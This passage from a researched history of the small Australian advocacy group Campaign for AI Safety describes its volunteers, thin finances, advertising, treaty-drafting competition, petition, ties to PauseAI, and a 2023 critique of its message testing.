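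There is better evidence that talking about extinction does not put politicians off. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, wrote that people had warned the campaign group ControlAI of "downside risks" and told it to talk about current issues instead. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. But ControlAI both approached politicians directly and advertised to the public, so its record only partly supports mass outreach. Those lawmakers have also not yet passed the regulation.

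Some who replied to PauseAI worried about who would end up controlling a movement. One passed on the argument that skilled political operators tend to take over public anger that amateurs have stirred up. AI companies might, for example, win an exemption for their own "safety research" and use a ban to shut out competitors. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to restrain the railways but which may have ended up protecting them from competition. They still favoured campaigning for a stop. PauseAI answered that a precise demand, a code of conduct and the power to withdraw its name from local groups would make a takeover harder.

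A movement's focus can also shift without anyone taking it over. A volunteer director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who joined cared much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI, and a participant in the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned existential risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* instead argues for a broad coalition that turns such people's anxiety and anger into political action. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that Americans who agreed with one kind of warning about AI also tended to agree with others, so campaigners may not have to choose between extinction and everyday harms. They would still have to agree on a demand, and a ban on superintelligence does little to help people who have lost their jobs to chatbots.

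Other critics questioned whether a movement was necessary or in the right place. The American government had recently banned an AI model, Anthropic's Fable, without a mass movement behind it. PauseAI conceded that it had gone too far in saying that politicians never act without public demand, but argued that one administration can undo what another does overnight. A potential donor pointed out that companies build the most advanced AI in the United States and China, where PauseAI did not operate (PauseAI US is a separate organisation). The donor guessed, while admitting to having no evidence for the number, that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it. Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China, and that they could not lobby Congress anyway.

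## Volunteers, money and early activities

The Campaign for AI Safety was a very small group, with AUD 37.33 in the bank at the end of June 2023. In its first seven months it sent at least seven submissions to governments and parliaments, advertised on the radio and on billboards, and held an international student competition.

### Legal form and volunteers

The Campaign for AI Safety called itself "an Australian unincorporated association" in its *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023). Under Australian law, such an association has no legal existence apart from its members. It generally cannot own property or sign contracts in its own name, so individuals must do so on its behalf and may be liable for its debts. It also does not have to register as a company or incorporated association, so the lack of any known registration record for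 the campaign is expected.

In its main submission to the New South Wales parliament in October, the Campaign for AI Safety called itself a not-for-profit association with members in Australia and other countries and no affiliation with any political group. It did not say whether it had incorporated or how many members it had.

Samoylov founded the campaign and in practice coordinated it, the job he had offered to do in his first post. A reader who commented on *Campaign for AI Safety* found the lack of names on the website "very odd". The complaint was fair, because the campaign was asking strangers for money and donors had no obvious way to check who was responsible for it. Samoylov did post and sign newsletters under his own name, and he later credited volunteers by name.

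In its 1 June newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety thanked Miles Tidmarsh and Sue Anne Wong for their work on a response to Britain's competition regulator, which had asked for information about foundation models (large models that other companies build products on). It also thanked Nayanika Kundu for early promotion of the student competition and Dee Kathuria for billboard wording and design formats. Wong also worked on the submission to the South Australian parliament, according to a later newsletter. From August, readers of the updates thanked Jolyn Khoo along with Samoylov, so Khoo probably helped to write or post them. The newsletters do not mention pay for any of this work.

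The law firm Shine Lawyers contributed separately. Atanaan Ilango and Benjamin Koh, from its class actions practice, wrote a submission dated 25 July 2023 to the federal consultation. The firm put the campaign's name in the title, which suggests that the two groups cooperated, but the campaign cited the document as Shine's own work and later borrowed its proposals on liability. When the campaign recommended those proposals, it did not mention that a class actions practice stands to gain business from rules that make AI companies easier to sue, though that interest doesn't make the proposals wrong.

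### The Slack group and PauseAI

In an early newsletter, probably from May 2023, the Campaign for AI Safety told readers about a new Slack group called AGI Moratorium HQ, which had more than 160 "like-minded people doing different things". These people were not necessarily members of the campaign, which had its own paid membership. CEEALAR, a charity that offered free accommodation, food and a stipend to people working towards a global moratorium on AGI, described the Slack group and PauseAI's Discord server as discussion spaces where people were organising various projects. The Slack group's size is therefore some evidence of interest in a moratorium in 2023, but it doesn't show how many people worked for Samoylov.

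PauseAI was a separate organisation too. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about existential risk. This makes the Australian campaign slightly older. The two groups helped each other mainly with publicity. Samoylov's newsletters announced PauseAI's protests in London, The Hague and elsewhere, and PauseAI directed Australians who wanted to take part to a channel in the Slack group. PauseAI mostly organised street protests, while the campaign mostly bought advertisements, ran surveys and wrote submissions.

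### Money

The campaign's known income came from donations and paid memberships. In the same early newsletter, Samoylov gave the balance as $2,073.24 and wrote that "more is spent per week". Taken literally, this means the campaign was spending more than its entire balance each week, but he may have meant only that it was spending money every week. He did not break down the costs.

In early August, the Campaign for AI Safety told readers that it had AUD 37.33 in its account on 30 June, the end of the financial year. By then it had promised AUD 5,500 in competition prizes, with the results due on 1 August, and was planning more billboards and audio advertisements.

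If Samoylov's remark about weekly spending was literally true, someone must have covered the gap. Samoylov himself is the most likely person, since he ran the campaign and could have paid bills without the money passing through its account, but no known source shows that he did. Donors could also have paid for particular advertisements directly, or new donations could have arrived in time for the prizes.

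Similarly, no known source establishes that Conjointly, Samoylov's survey software company, gave the campaign money, software or staff time. The campaign ran many surveys, so free or discounted software from the company would have been convenient. In his founding post, though, Samoylov said only that he ran a market research company, and did not name it or offer its help.

The campaign's accounts for the year to June 2023 might help answer some of these questions, but only paid members could see them. Small associations often keep their accounts private, though doing so is in some tension with Samoylov's argument that democracy needs openness. No grants or later accounts are known. In September and October the campaign was still asking readers for donations to pay for advertisements in London, so it probably had no large funder by then.

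### Advertisements

Samoylov tested a radio advertisement on Star 102.7 FM and 4CA 846 AM in Cairns, in northern Queensland. He learned that such an advertisement has to mention AI several times, because some listeners tune in halfway through. He gave no figures for how many people heard the advertisement or visited the website because of it. He asked readers for feedback and said it would not be the last advertisement.

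The campaign also tested billboard designs in surveys. By 1 June it had put up new billboards in San Francisco, the only city where it had billboards at the time, and it asked for donations to reach others. It did not explain why it chose San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, so the billboards could reach people who build advanced AI, but they could do little to help a petition or a parliamentary submission in Australia.

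The campaign never really focused on one country. Four of its seven known submissions went to Australian governments or parliaments, two to Britain and one to Canada. It also surveyed people in the United States and Taiwan. With so little money, it might have achieved more by concentrating on one place.

The Campaign for AI Safety got its best press coverage from the Roy Morgan poll. It listed coverage of the poll in five publications, including Startup Daily and Women's Agenda, and a mention on Sky News. It listed no coverage of its billboards or radio advertisement. News outlets may find a percentage easier to report than an advertisement, but the poll also gave the campaign a reason to contact them.

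### The treaty competition

The Campaign for AI Safety announced its student competition on 28 April 2023. It invited students of law, philosophy and related subjects anywhere in the world to draft a treaty of up to ten pages, with prizes of AUD 4,000, 1,000 and 500. The brief took its main ideas from Yudkowsky's article in TIME. A draft had to include:

- the closure of large clusters of the chips used to train AI
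- a ban on training any model, or combination of models, with more than 500 million parameters
- a ban on using quantum computers for anything related to AI
- a general moratorium on large-scale research and development of AI capabilities
- national laws making it a crime to develop AGI or superintelligence
- an international body to oversee the treaty, and effective means of enforcing it

The limit of 500 million parameters was very strict. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had three times as many, and GPT-3 had 350 times as many. Less than six months later, the campaign asked New South Wales to ban only the development of general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4. Parameter count alone is also a poor measure of a model's power, because developers can make a small model more powerful by training it on much more data.

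The brief also required the treaty to stay in force until there was universal agreement that resuming the research was safe and ethical. Read literally, this would let one country keep the moratorium going forever. That suits someone who thinks a mistake would kill everyone, but it would make governments less willing to sign. The brief left out Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on rogue data centres, so students had to work out how to deal with a country that refused to comply.

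Six judges assessed the drafts for clarity, legality, effectiveness and comprehensiveness:

| Judge | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| John Zeleznikow | Law professor, La Trobe University |
| Neville Rochow KC | Barrister and adjunct associate professor, University of Adelaide |
| Guzyal Hill | Senior lecturer, Charles Darwin University |
| Jose-Miguel Bello Villarino | Research fellow, University of Sydney |
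| Udomo Ali | Lawyer and researcher, University of Benin, Nigeria |
| Raymond Sun | Technology lawyer, Herbert Smith Freehills |

This was a respectable panel for an association about two months old. Agreeing to judge student work does not mean endorsing a moratorium, and the campaign did not claim that the judges had endorsed one.

The campaign paid for some of the competition's publicity, including *Advancing AI Safety* (2023), a sponsored article on Above the Law, a news site for American lawyers. In it, the campaign gave "Survival of our species" as the first reason to enter, ahead of intellectual stimulation, recognition and the prize money. Samoylov (2023) also reported a feature in the Harvard Crimson's newsletter and an Instagram campaign that began on 22 June.

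Entries closed in mid-July. The judges were still finishing their scores in early August, and the campaign announced the winners around the end of the month. Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee shared first place, Ketan Aggarwal came second and Kanishk Kumar Singh came third. The campaign published the entries on its website, and anyone could reuse the drafts because entrants had to waive their copyright. The newsletters do not give the number of entries or report that any government or international body used one.

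### The Melbourne protest and the petition

On 16 June 2023, PauseAI held a protest outside the Melbourne Convention and Exhibition Centre, where OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was speaking. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) urged the Australian government to lead the way on a pause and to press for one at the AI safety summit Britain was planning for later that year. The protesters planned to be there when the audience arrived and when it left. According to Samoylov's newsletter, Michael Huang organised the protest and "several activists" attended. As far as the newsletters show, the campaign only publicised the protest.

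PauseAI Australia now lists this protest under February 2023. That must be a mistake, since PauseAI did not exist until May. The protest's original event page gives the June date, and Samoylov reported on the protest later that month.

Samoylov also started petition EN5163 to the Australian House of Representatives in his own name. It had 53 signatures about three weeks before signing closed on 12 July. The House received it on 31 July and referred it to Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, who had 90 days, until 29 October, to respond. The final number of signatures is unknown, as is whether Husic replied. The campaign did not mention the petition in its late October newsletter.

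Fifty-three signatures is very few for a petition that anyone in Australia could find online, especially as the campaign had asked its readers to share it. A British petition for a global moratorium, which Greg Colbourn started and the campaign promoted, had 48 signatures in September and the same number in late October. In 2025, PauseAI Australia collected 168 signatures in 30 days for a petition on safety tests and a treaty, and received an official response from the minister. All these numbers are tiny, but an Australian petition can reach a minister with few signatures, so starting one was an easy way to put the question to the government.

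### The last known activity

The Campaign for AI Safety's latest documented activities date from the last days of October 2023, shortly before the British summit at Bletchley Park. It was running a few billboards in London that called for a pause on "AI scaling", meaning the training of ever larger models, and acknowledged that ControlAI was running a bigger campaign in the city. It had also surveyed people in Taiwan about AI, sharing the results only with paid subscribers, and was updating its main policy document.

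By then, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic News, had published two articles criticizing how groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory tested messages. According to the summary in Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she accused them of manipulating the public to make a fringe idea mainstream. She said they found out which wording worked best on each audience, then lobbied governments for severe restrictions. In one example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

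The campaign replied that she had cherry-picked screenshots from its website to support a "contrived narrative", and that she had made more people aware of its work. The campaign did test messages, as she described, but Samoylov had announced the tests in his newsletters and asked readers to contribute messages. Political parties and charities test their wording too. Her stronger point is that a message chosen because it persuades people may not be the one that informs them best. Fears about the campaign's influence seem exaggerated, given how little money it had and how few people signed its petition.

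It is unclear whether the campaign still operates. No later activity or closure announcement is known. An unincorporated association can stop work without notice, and the end of the summit would have been a natural time to do so. PauseAI Australia now does much of the same work, such as petitions, submissions and meetings with politicians. Its list of activities up to April 2026 does not mention the Campaign for AI Safety.
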